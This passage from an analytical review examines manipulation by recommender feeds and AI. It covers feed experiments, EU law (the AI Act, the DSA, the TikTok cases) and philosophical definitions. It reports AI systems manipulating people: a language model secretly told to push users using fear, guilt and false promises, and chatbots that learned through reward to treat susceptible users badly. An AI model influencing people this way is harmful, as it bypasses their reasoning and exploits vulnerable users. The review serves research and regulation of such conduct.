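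The experiment also doesn't support Russell's particular story. The algorithm made people's opinions more conservative without making them more hostile to the other party, and nobody measured whether they became easier to predict.

### Changing which posts people see

Researchers can also alter a feed themselves instead of comparing the feeds a platform offers. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes one such experiment, which the journal *Science* published in 2025. The researchers built a browser extension that reordered posts on X as people opened the site. A language model scored political posts on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants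 normally saw.

The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, with the altered feed on the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. In a survey afterwards, participants rated the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more gave ratings 2.48 degrees colder. Seeing fewer such posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but the researchers found no effect on emotions in the survey.

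This experiment is the clearest evidence so far that the content of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, and it fits with the tiny effects found in Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment. But it doesn't show that X's own ranking has this effect, because the researchers decided which posts to move.

Almost three quarters of the participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. They had agreed to take part in a study, so this was not concealment like Facebook's. But the result shows that a company could change a ranking enough to affect people's attitudes without most of them noticing.

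Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added reliable news, posts likely to interest both parties, or posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

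Across all five alternatives, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they rated their own party less warmly. Taken separately, only the alternative that added news and the one that also demoted outrage had a statistically significant effect. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

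These effects are small, and only three of the ten outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance changed significantly. But the researchers could alter feeds only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues also makes it less likely that this one was a fluke.

| Experiment or audit | Length | What people saw | How people changed |
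|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues, Twitter | One survey | The ranking added anger and partisan hostility | They felt worse about opponents just after reading |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Up to three months | The chronological feed added political and untrustworthy content | No significant change in polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Seven weeks | The ranking added conservative content and activists | More conservative opinions, but only after switching on |
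| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Seven days | Researchers added or demoted hostile posts | About 2 degrees colder or warmer towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | Up to six months | Researchers tried five new rankings | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

### What a few weeks can miss

The experiments with Meta are good evidence against large, fast effects that disappear when the algorithm is removed, but much weaker evidence against slow ones. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for several decades. If rankings now cause half of that annual rise, or 0.3 degrees, moving people to a chronological feed for three months would prevent a rise of only 0.075 degrees, even if it removed the whole effect.

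Piccardi and colleagues planned for about 600 participants in order to detect a difference of 2 degrees. An effect of 0.075 degrees is about 27 times smaller, and the number of people needed grows with the square of that ratio, so an equally sensitive experiment would need more than 400,000 participants. Yet 0.3 degrees a year adds up to 6 degrees in twenty years. Some attitudes may also take longer to change than others. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests this is why opinions on current issues shifted in the experiment on X while party loyalties didn't.

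An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people. If a ranking made 2 per cent of users 10 degrees colder towards their opponents and left everyone else alone, the average would change by 0.2 degrees. Similarly, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained treated most of its simulated users well and the few susceptible ones badly.

Experiments that assign individuals to different feeds also miss effects that reach everyone at once. If angry posts get more attention, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and people with chronological feeds will see those too. Milli and colleagues make this point about the experiment on Facebook and Instagram. The modelling paper *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) illustrates it with an analysis in which chronological feeds make the whole debate less segregated,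 although the experiment on X found no effect on individuals' polarisation.

None of this is evidence that slow effects exist. Failing to detect an effect doesn't support the view that rankings have one too small for any experiment to detect. Shah is still right to demand data, but the studies that provide it have to run for longer, start with new users and look for unusual individuals as well as averages.

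### Why outsiders cannot see the reward

Suppose an experiment did show that a video site had made Nina more partisan. The site might have shown her political videos because she was likely to watch them that day, or because its algorithm had learned in training that partisans watch more later. Only the second explanation would fit Russell's claim, but her feed could look the same in both cases.

To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what the company rewards the system for, how far ahead it counts those rewards, and what the system predicted when it chose each video. They could then approximate the comparison Kasirzadeh and Evans propose, between the actual system and one that got no reward for changing her. Outside observers see only the videos the site showed her.

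The bias that Gauthier and colleagues found is just as hard to explain. X's algorithm may promote conservative posts because they get more replies, because an engineer changed a setting for some other reason, or because the owner, Elon Musk, wanted it to. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, so his preferences can't be the whole explanation. But that finding doesn't show whether the system's reward contributed to the bias.

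Experiments on feeds offer some indirect evidence, which does not much favour Russell. If platforms profited from making people hostile, feeds that made them less hostile should reduce use. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. They also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 0.4 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.3 minutes more on X. At least on X, the existing ranking apparently did not maximise the time people spent.

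This evidence is limited because a feed can gain or lose users' time through the posts it shows, without changing the users themselves. A platform could test Russell's claim more directly by randomly assigning new users to two rankings for a year and then showing both groups the same posts. If the platform could predict one group's clicks more accurately, and that group had also become more extreme, that would be evidence for the effect he describes. The platform would still have to check whether the system had learned to produce that effect.

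Researchers' access to platforms limits even the simpler studies. Researchers who work with a company can reach large samples and use its records, but they depend on its cooperation. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help and had to take most participants' word that they had kept to the assigned feed. They also point out that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Browser extensions let researchers choose how posts are ranked, but only among the posts they can collect. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) proposes making more use of open platforms, where outsiders can run experiments more freely. Those experiments could teach us a good deal about how people respond to different rankings, but not what YouTube or TikTok rewards.

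### Counting techniques separately from results

Researchers who study language models have better access, because they can give a model instructions, record everything it writes and compare this with what people do next. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro this way and released some of the results in the model's documentation in 2025. A fuller account, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026), describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

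Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges. The researchers had secretly told the model which way to push them. In one version, they also told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they didn't ask for such techniques and told it not to deceive people. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

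The researchers counted how often the model used eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and pressure to conform. They call this frequency "propensity". They separately measured "efficacy", the change in what people believed or did. They consider a manipulative attempt a harm in itself, even if the person ignores it, because it is meant to bypass the person's reasoning.

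The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations. There, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one when the researchers had asked for them, and 8.8 per cent did when they hadn't. Yet both versions influenced people more than the cards did on three of four measures, with no significant difference between the two versions.

Results also varied by technique. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged others or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it was.

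Results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. A company therefore can't assume a model will be harmless in one setting because it seems harmless in another.

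The efficacy figures don't measure successful manipulation on their own, as the researchers recognise, because a person may have changed her mind after hearing a good argument. Counting techniques is also difficult. On Noggle's account, for instance, an appeal to fear isn't manipulative if the danger warrants it. But keeping the counts separate prevents researchers from treating every change of mind as manipulation or excusing every attempt that fails.

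A similar measurement of a feed would have to count what the ranking adds, since other people write the posts. Suppose posts that exaggerate a danger make up 4 per cent of the candidates X gathers for Ana and 10 per cent of those it shows her, so the ranking has added 6 percentage points. The researchers would also have to count the platform's own techniques, such as promoting videos without a label, displaying false match scores or timing an advertisement for when someone feels low. Reading the posts would not reveal these, so the researchers would need the platform's internal records.

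To measure efficacy, researchers would have to vary at random how many such posts people saw. They couldn't just compare users who saw many with users who saw few, because a recommender shows more of these posts to people who already respond to them. They would ask users about their beliefs, moods and wishes at the start and again over many months, and record what users did. Finally, they would explain the ranking to users and ask whether those users still approved of how they had changed.

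Even then, researchers would know only that the feed used certain techniques and had certain effects. To find out whether the reward was responsible, they would need to compare at least two recommenders that differed only in what their training rewarded. For example, one could be rewarded for today's clicks and the other for next month's visits. If only the second learned to show people posts that changed them, that would be good evidence that the reward was the cause. Researchers with a browser extension could not build these recommenders, but a platform could do so from its own data.

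## How law draws the line

Legislators who want to ban manipulation have to choose among the conditions that philosophers dispute, because a regulator needs to know what to prove. The European Union made its choice in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. The article covers both hidden and deceptive influence, and it doesn't require anyone to have intended the result. It does require that the influence cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, a condition that most philosophical definitions leave out.

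### The wording of the AI Act

The article applies to companies that supply an AI system in the EU and to those that use one. To show that a system breaks the rule, a regulator has to establish that:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
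- people therefore decide something they would otherwise not have decided; and
- significant harm to them or to others results, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) recommends reading the prohibition narrowly. These guidelines are the fullest official account of what the article means, but they are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the article's meaning.

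The Commission counts as subliminal both images that flash past too quickly to see and techniques that leave people unaware of how an influence works or what it does to their decisions. This is broader than covert influence as Susser and colleagues define it, because it applies even when the target could easily have found out. Taken literally, it would cover nearly every recommender, since few users know how their feed is ranked. The Commission's examples also include misdirection, or drawing attention to some content so that people overlook the rest.

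Purposefully manipulative techniques are those designed or objectively aimed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, includes techniques that people know about but can't resist, which is consistent with the view of the covert account's critics. If a chatbot openly tempted Gorin's recovering alcoholic until she relapsed, it could break the law even if she understood what it was doing.

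Techniques can count as "purposefully" manipulative under the Act even if no person intended the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or learns to use them because they lead people to rate it more highly, as happened with the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues. The system falls outside this part of the ban if its manipulative behaviour is merely incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The Act therefore distinguishes a pattern of manipulation from a chance occurrence, much as the functional definitions of intent do.

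Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, and again the law does not require intent to deceive. Philosophers who define deception as intentional would call some of these cases mistakes. But the Commission usually exempts chatbots that accidentally give false information, provided the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

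### An informed decision

According to the Commission, people make an informed decision when they understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect their behaviour. This standard is demanding, because someone choosing a film from a list of recommendations seldom thinks about how the list affects her. Yet her choice is hardly impaired in any serious way. The word "appreciably" has to exclude such cases, and the Commission takes it to require a substantial reduction in someone's ability to decide.

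In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) commented on a draft that already contained most of this wording. They proposed that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement makes the definition circular if we also identify manipulation by its effect on informed decisions. The other three aren't circular, but they are little help in judging whether someone who understands everything and still can't stop scrolling has been manipulated.

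Franklin and colleagues also objected that the draft protected behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what people want today and affect what they do only much later, when the link would be hard to show. The final article still refers to behaviour and decisions. The Commission has since reduced the gap by including effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, and by saying that the harm can appear at any time as long as it is reasonably likely. Nina, whose political viewing doubled in five months, would still have to point to a decision the site had distorted.

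### Harm and lawful persuasion

To decide whether harm is significant, the Commission looks at how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. In one of its examples, a music service detects listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The service is unlikely to do them significant harm, so the AI Act's ban doesn't apply. The ban also doesn't apply to a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, even if they feel some discomfort. The chatbot is legal under the Act, but Susser and colleagues would probably call it manipulative, just as they do the friends who secretly post articles about calories to keep a man from drinking.

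The Commission also exempts lawful persuasion, which it describes as open about its aims and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves. Personalised recommendations count as persuasion if they rely on transparent algorithms, users' preferences and user controls. Recommendations that use imperceptible images to steer people count as manipulation. Most social media feeds fall between these examples. X's feed, for example, shows only visible posts, but it ranks them largely by predicted engagement rather than stated preferences.

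### Putting a feed through the article

Ana's feed put a political jibe first because it was likely to draw a reply, and she replied angrily. Mia, an adult recovering from an eating disorder, used a video app that ranked videos by watch time. After she paused on a video about dieting, the app showed her dozens more over the following weeks.

| Condition | Ana | Mia |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system in use | Met | Met |
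| A prohibited technique | Doubtful, since she sees the post but not why it comes first | Arguable, if the system has learned to exploit viewers who can't look away |
| A distorted decision | Weak, since she could easily have scrolled past | Plausible, if she resumes a diet she had decided to give up |
| Significant harm | Not met | Met, if her disorder returns |

Ana's case fails because a bad-tempered reply isn't a significant harm. Mia's case could succeed, but a regulator would have trouble proving that the company used a manipulative technique and that it caused her relapse. The company can argue that its system only showed her what she watched, and that people relapse for many reasons. The Commission accepts that a company isn't responsible for outside causes it couldn't reasonably foresee.

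The company's internal records would be better evidence. If its own tests had shown that people with Mia's viewing pattern watched more diet videos the worse they felt, and managers had left the ranking unchanged, the exploitation would be hard to call incidental and the harm would have been foreseeable. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that the app caused Mia's relapse, because harm only has to be reasonably likely. Without such records, an ordinary feed that ranks by engagement would probably survive a legal challenge.

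If Mia were fifteen, the regulator could use Article 5(1)(b), which forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It doesn't require an impaired ability to make informed decisions, since the law treats children as less able to protect themselves. The Commission's examples include systems that use addictive schedules of rewards to keep young people dependent. The Commission distinguishes these systems from legitimate attempts to increase engagement, which respect users' autonomy and don't lead to significant harm.

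### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has rules that apply without proof of significant harm. Article 25 forbids platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to decide freely. It targets "dark patterns", such as making a subscription much harder to cancel than to start. It does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

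A deceptive badge fits Article 25 better than a ranking does. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for deceiving users with the blue tick, which they took as a sign that X had verified an account even though anyone could pay for one. It is less clear whether choosing one post over another counts as designing an interface, particularly if the feed's buttons and labels don't mislead users.

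Article 27 addresses concealment by requiring platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most important criteria, give reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. Ana could therefore learn that predicted replies matter a great deal, though not their exact weight. But few people read terms and conditions, and a TikTok viewer who did might not learn from a general list of criteria that staff had promoted the video she was watching.

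Under Article 38, very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. A platform might offer posts in order of date, for example. Users can then leave the usual feed without anyone having to show that it is manipulative. The protection is incomplete because, after switching, people may still follow accounts that the algorithm led them to, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

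### Paid places in search results

EU consumer law has a much clearer rule on paid rankings, which can deceive readers who take them for honest judgements. Since May 2022, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned traders from showing search results without clearly disclosing which are advertisements and which products rank higher because someone paid. The directive lists this practice as unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that it misled any customer or changed their choice.

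The law that introduced the ban also treats indirect payment as payment. A travel site must disclose a higher commission that a hotel accepts specifically to move up the list, but it need not disclose an ordinary fee that every hotel pays to appear. This resolves much of the difficulty about the site that sorts hotels under "our picks". But the rule covers only results that answer a consumer's search. A feed that recommends products before anyone has searched for them falls under the directive's general rules on misleading practices, which require a regulator to show that the average consumer might have decided differently.

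### TikTok and the risk of harm

The Commission's most important cases about recommenders rely on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA rather than these provisions. The two articles require very large platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including risks from their algorithms. The Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024. Two years later, it preliminarily found that the company had met neither requirement (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). It made a similar finding about the For You feed on 6 November 2026.

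| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | Recommendations that keep supplying similar videos |
| Harm feared | Compulsive use and reduced self-control | Anxiety, dissatisfaction with one's body, worse eating disorders |
| Weakness in TikTok's safeguards | Users can easily dismiss the time limits | Similar videos return after a user taps "not interested" |
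| Changes suggested | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender | Stop using viewing time, give more weight to stated preferences |

The November case concerns legal videos. Officials worry about the effect of watching dozens of clips about dieting, though one may be harmless, according to UNN's *The EU has brought serious accusations against TikTok*, which relays a Guardian report. An official acknowledged that the Commission was targeting a business model that depends on engagement, the Khaleej Times reported in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026).

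TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users direct control over what they saw, according to the Los Angeles Times in *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026). Both sets of findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6 per cent of annual turnover. In July 2026 the Commission also told Meta to change the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram.

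These cases rest on harm and poor precautions. The Commission doesn't allege that TikTok deceived viewers or hid anything from them, so TikTok could publish every detail of its ranking and still lose. The approach closely resembles Graff's account of online influence, in which a company is to blame for predictable risks to people's autonomy whatever it intended. In February the Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. If the law requires a company to check for such signs, it can't use its failure to check as a defence.

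The Commission still has to show that the risk is real. In its February announcement, it says cautiously that research links such features to compulsive behaviour, but it gives no figures. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) cites two Amnesty International studies that documented how the feed could draw children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Young people and bereaved parents also told Amnesty that the feed had made teenagers' struggles worse. This is good evidence of what the feed selects and a serious reason to investigate its effects, but it doesn't establish how often the feed makes someone ill.

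The suggested remedy would also change the system's incentives. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, its recommender would be rewarded less for finding videos that people regret but can't stop watching. It could still be rewarded for changing what people like or share. Giving more weight to stated preferences would help Mia if she asked to stop seeing diet videos.

### New rules in Europe and lawsuits in America

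The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to a proposal before it becomes law. The act could fill a gap between Article 25, which is suited to buttons and labels, and the AI Act, which requires significant harm.

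In the United States, a federal law called Section 230 largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have therefore focused on the design of the platforms, which they argue harms young people. In September 2026 TikTok avoided a trial in Alabama by agreeing to pay the state at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, the Khaleej Times reports. The complaint was about danger to young people, and the settlement leaves open whether a court would have found the design unlawful, let alone manipulative.

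### Sunstein's right against manipulation

Cass Sunstein thinks people should have a right not to be manipulated. His working definition of manipulation, in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), is influence that fails to respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Trickery and hidden influence often fail to respect this capacity, so the definition covers many of the cases that other philosophers use to support their own accounts. It also separates manipulation from coercion, which usually involves an open threat.

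He doesn't claim the definition covers all manipulation. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, which has the same title as Noggle's, he doubts that any single definition could, and he offers two. He wants definitions that capture important cases, and he leaves open whether a manipulative act is wrong on balance.

Sunstein has acknowledged that a general legal ban on manipulation could be vague and too broad. In an earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft*, he recommended starting with particular practices that take people's money or time without their real consent. One example in his book is a hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night and leaves out $90 in compulsory fees. A legislature can ban hidden fees without deciding what all manipulation has in common. Legislators need only an approximate definition to choose what to ban, because courts then apply the specific ban.

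This works well for hotels but less well for another of his examples, a platform whose AI learns what each user is most likely to click until some of them seem addicted. Legislators could list infinite scroll or autoplay, but not every technique a system might discover, so the AI Act needs a general rule as well as the consumer law's list. Anyone drafting a right against manipulation would face the same choice between a precise list that misses new methods and a general standard that companies find hard to predict.

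### Proving intent, and judging influence made for one person

A general standard that depends on intent would be hard to enforce. Companies rarely record a wish to manipulate anyone, and a system may learn to manipulate people without the company knowing. Franklin and colleagues suggest relying instead on Carroll and colleagues' definitions of incentives, intent and covertness. They admit that it is hard to say what counts as planning by an AI, and that manipulation isn't always covert.

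The AI Act avoids much of the difficulty of proving intent because it also covers techniques that have the effect of distorting people's decisions, even if that was not their objective. But a regulator still has to show that the technique is likely to have that effect, and the best evidence is usually in the company's records. An individual suing under a right like Sunstein's would be in an even weaker position. The DSA addresses the problem of evidence by requiring the largest platforms to document the risks and what they did about them, and it treats a missing or careless assessment as a breach in itself.

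Personalisation creates a different problem, because consumer law traditionally asks how a practice would affect an average consumer, someone reasonably well informed and observant. The Court of Justice has accepted that such a person may be subject to cognitive biases, but the test still assumes that many people see roughly the same thing. A shopping app might send each of a million customers a different message, timed for the moment when that customer is least able to refuse. An average person who read any one of these messages at an ordinary moment might resist it, so every message could pass the test even if the campaign worked on thousands of people.

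The European Commission starts with the average member of the targeted group, but lets regulators consider a particular individual when influence is closely tailored. Considering individuals would protect people like the few susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Companies may object that they can't foresee how every unusual person will react. A fairer test might apply to the method of selection instead of the message, because the app's managers know whether they built a system to find out when each customer is weakest, even if they don't know what will sway any one of them.

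## Where the definitions disagree, and whether one is needed

Anyone who bans manipulation, audits for it or trains systems to avoid it has to choose a test, and that choice determines which services fail. Six invented cases show how much the result depends on the test.

- A shopping app has a shelf called "Picked for you". Brands have bought half the places on it, and the managers know that shoppers take every item for a prediction of their taste. A shopper buys a kettle from the shelf. She likes it, and would keep it even if she learned about the payment.
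- A social feed trained to increase time spent shows Leila distressing posts after eleven at night, because she stays longer when she is upset. Nobody at the company has noticed. She sleeps badly and wishes she had put the phone down.
- A video service starts the next episode after a ten-second countdown, the same for every viewer. Ben knows exactly why it does this and resents it, but he often watches one more episode than he meant to.
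- A maths tutoring program orders its exercises so that pupils come to understand fractions. Training rewards it when their understanding improves.
- Omar asks a running app to show him his friends' faster times, because envy gets him out of the door. The app learns which friends' times work best. Months later he is still glad he asked.
- A site shows posts strictly by date. Over a year its readers become more partisan, because the partisan accounts they follow post most often. Many of them are sorry about the change.

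The table has five tests: whether someone deceives the user, whether the influence is hidden from her, whether it is indifferent to her reasons in Klenk's sense, whether changing her would increase a trained system's reward, and whether she rejects the change once she knows how it happened.

| Case | Deception | Concealment | Indifference | Rewarded influence | Unendorsed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
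| Paid items "picked for you" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Feed that upsets Leila at night | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autoplay that Ben resents | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maths tutor | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Omar's envy feed | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chronological feed | No | No | No | No | Yes |

No two cases have the same set of answers, and none meets all five tests.

Only the shopping shelf involves deception, because it is the only case where someone makes a claim they know to be false. If the app marked the paid items "sponsored", it would no longer deceive shoppers or hide anything important from them. But the managers still wouldn't care whether a paid placement showed anyone a good reason to buy a kettle, so the shelf would still fail the indifference test, as would most advertising.

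Leila's feed differs from the shelf in that nobody knows what the feed is doing. She may notice that it is grim at night, but she has no way to discover that the timing follows from how long she stays, so the table lists the influence as concealed. Susser and colleagues require someone to hide the influence on purpose. By their full definition, nobody manipulates Leila until an employee finds out and the company keeps quiet, even though her nights are equally bad before and after that discovery.

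The tests give different answers for autoplay because its influence is open. Ben understands the countdown completely, so it doesn't manipulate him if manipulation has to be hidden. By the indifference test, the service does manipulate him, since it would use the countdown whether or not he had any reason to watch another episode. The table has a "no" under rewarded influence only because a programmer set the countdown's length by hand. If the company replaced it with a model that learned the best length for each viewer, the answer would become "yes", though Ben's evenings might not change. An engineer can use a test based on training rewards to decide where to look, but the test will miss anything that people built without training.

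The maths tutor has the opposite problem. It earns its reward by changing what pupils believe, just as Leila's feed earns more by changing how she feels. Nobody minds, because the beliefs are true and the exercises show pupils why. But with a small change to the reward, from understanding to correct answers, the tutor might drill pupils in a trick that works on the test but teaches them nothing about fractions, and it would then be indifferent to their reasons too.

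The app doesn't show Omar why running is good for him, so it is as indifferent as autoplay, but he gave it permission knowing how it works. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) counts someone who sets an alarm clock ten minutes fast to create a false sense of urgency as manipulating himself. Omar has done much the same with an app. His permission matters only while it lasts, so if he asked the app to stop and it carried on because he was running more, he would have the same complaint as Ben.

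The chronological feed doesn't select posts for their effect on readers, so hardly anyone would say it manipulates them. Yet its readers may regret what happened to them as much as Leila does. A test based only on what happened to the user would not distinguish between the two feeds.

Combining the tests doesn't help much. If a case had to meet all five to count as manipulation, none of the six would, and if meeting one were enough, all six would, including the maths tutor. Requiring any three would count the shopping shelf and Leila's feed, which many people would probably accept. But it would leave out autoplay, and there is no obvious reason to give the five tests equal weight or to set the threshold at three.

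### A concept with no fixed boundary

Some philosophers would expect results like these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". The word is connected to features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethical conduct and playing on non-rational impulses, but none of them is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. On this view, there is no single feature that all cases share.

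Cohen reaches a similar conclusion after testing the main definitions. To show that deception isn't always manipulation, he describes a grumpy man, Smith, who is waiting at a traffic light when a stranger asks whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows that it does, but he says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He has lied, but Cohen doesn't think he has manipulated anyone. The lie took no understanding of the stranger's mind, and Smith only wanted him to go away.

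Cohen challenges the idea that manipulation is a milder pressure than coercion by comparing two men who want your shoes. One threatens to beat you up if you don't hand them over. The other, a rich man who enjoys toying with people, offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the offer much harder to resist than the threat, yet most people would call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative. Cohen also gives a counterexample to Noggle's view that manipulation always works through a mistake. You don't want to go camping, so your partner calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer, and your partner has manipulated you into going, even though you are right that going is better than disappointing them.

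These are good examples, but Cohen himself says that a few counterexamples don't refute a definition of something social, because we should expect some vagueness. If he is right, the examples show that the existing definitions have exceptions, but not that manipulation has no definition. We still have to decide how many exceptions to accept.

Cohen's own proposal is that manipulation is a cluster concept, which means that an influence counts as manipulation to the extent that it resembles the clearest examples. The resemblance depends on a metaphor he calls mechanification, in which one person operates another like a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the features that make the metaphor fit include:

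- an intention to influence someone in this way;
- getting into the target's head;
- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities;
- a lack of transparency;
- effects the target doesn't want; and
- a departure from what people would expect in the situation.

Many of these come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between clear cases of manipulation and clear cases of something else.

Leila's feed would be close to a clear case of manipulation. It exploits a vulnerability, she can't see how it works, she doesn't want the result, and few people expect an app to keep them up by upsetting them. It lacks only the intention. Autoplay has an unwanted effect and exploits a weakness, but Ben can see it and by now expects it. The chronological feed has little except the unwanted effect. This ordering seems right, and Cohen's account has the advantage of letting us place autoplay somewhere between a swindle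 and something entirely innocent.

The account is less useful when people disagree. Ben and the video service could agree about every item on the list and still dispute whether autoplay is manipulative, because the list doesn't specify how much each item counts. The metaphor doesn't settle the dispute either. Every recommender adjusts what a person sees and records what he does next, as one might when operating a machine, but so does the maths tutor.

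Cohen also argues that manipulation is "not even typically bad". He counts much ordinary tact as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes smoothly. In his example of an ordinary morning, a tenant smiles broadly at a grouchy landlord to stay on his good side, and a parent gets a small girl out of her pajamas by telling her that dressing fast would show she is "truly a grown up". Cohen sets out this account in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), which describes manipulation as a "lubricant" of social friction and defends its role in a good life.

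If we use the word this broadly, he is probably right that most manipulation is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who call an influence manipulative usually mean to criticise it, and that a neutral definition still leaves us to explain why the bad cases are bad. Excusing platforms on these grounds would also be a mistake, because they know far more about their users than their users know about them. The landlord meets his tenant every day and can choose whether to smile back, whereas Leila's feed uses records of thousands of her evenings and she has no comparable information about how it works.

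### Judging the troubling feature directly

If the boundary of manipulation is so hard to find, it may be better not to look for it. Anne Barnhill, who defended her own definition in 2014, takes this view in a chapter of the 2022 volume edited by Jongepier and Klenk. She thinks that when people call an online influence manipulative, philosophers should ask which feature prompted the complaint and whether it is objectionable. The existing definitions remain useful as a list of features to look for.

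Barnhill's example is Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which kept a database of persuadable voters and the issues they cared about most, then wrote to them about his positions on those issues. She supposes, for the sake of argument, that every message was true and left the voter better informed. On one early account, which contrasts manipulation with improving a person's understanding, this isn't psychological manipulation. On Noggle's or Sunstein's account, the answer depends on how much a voter ought to know about the positions she would dislike. Philosophers could agree on every fact about the campaign, and even on a definition, and still reach different verdicts because they disagree about what democracy requires of voters. It seems more efficient to discuss that question openly.

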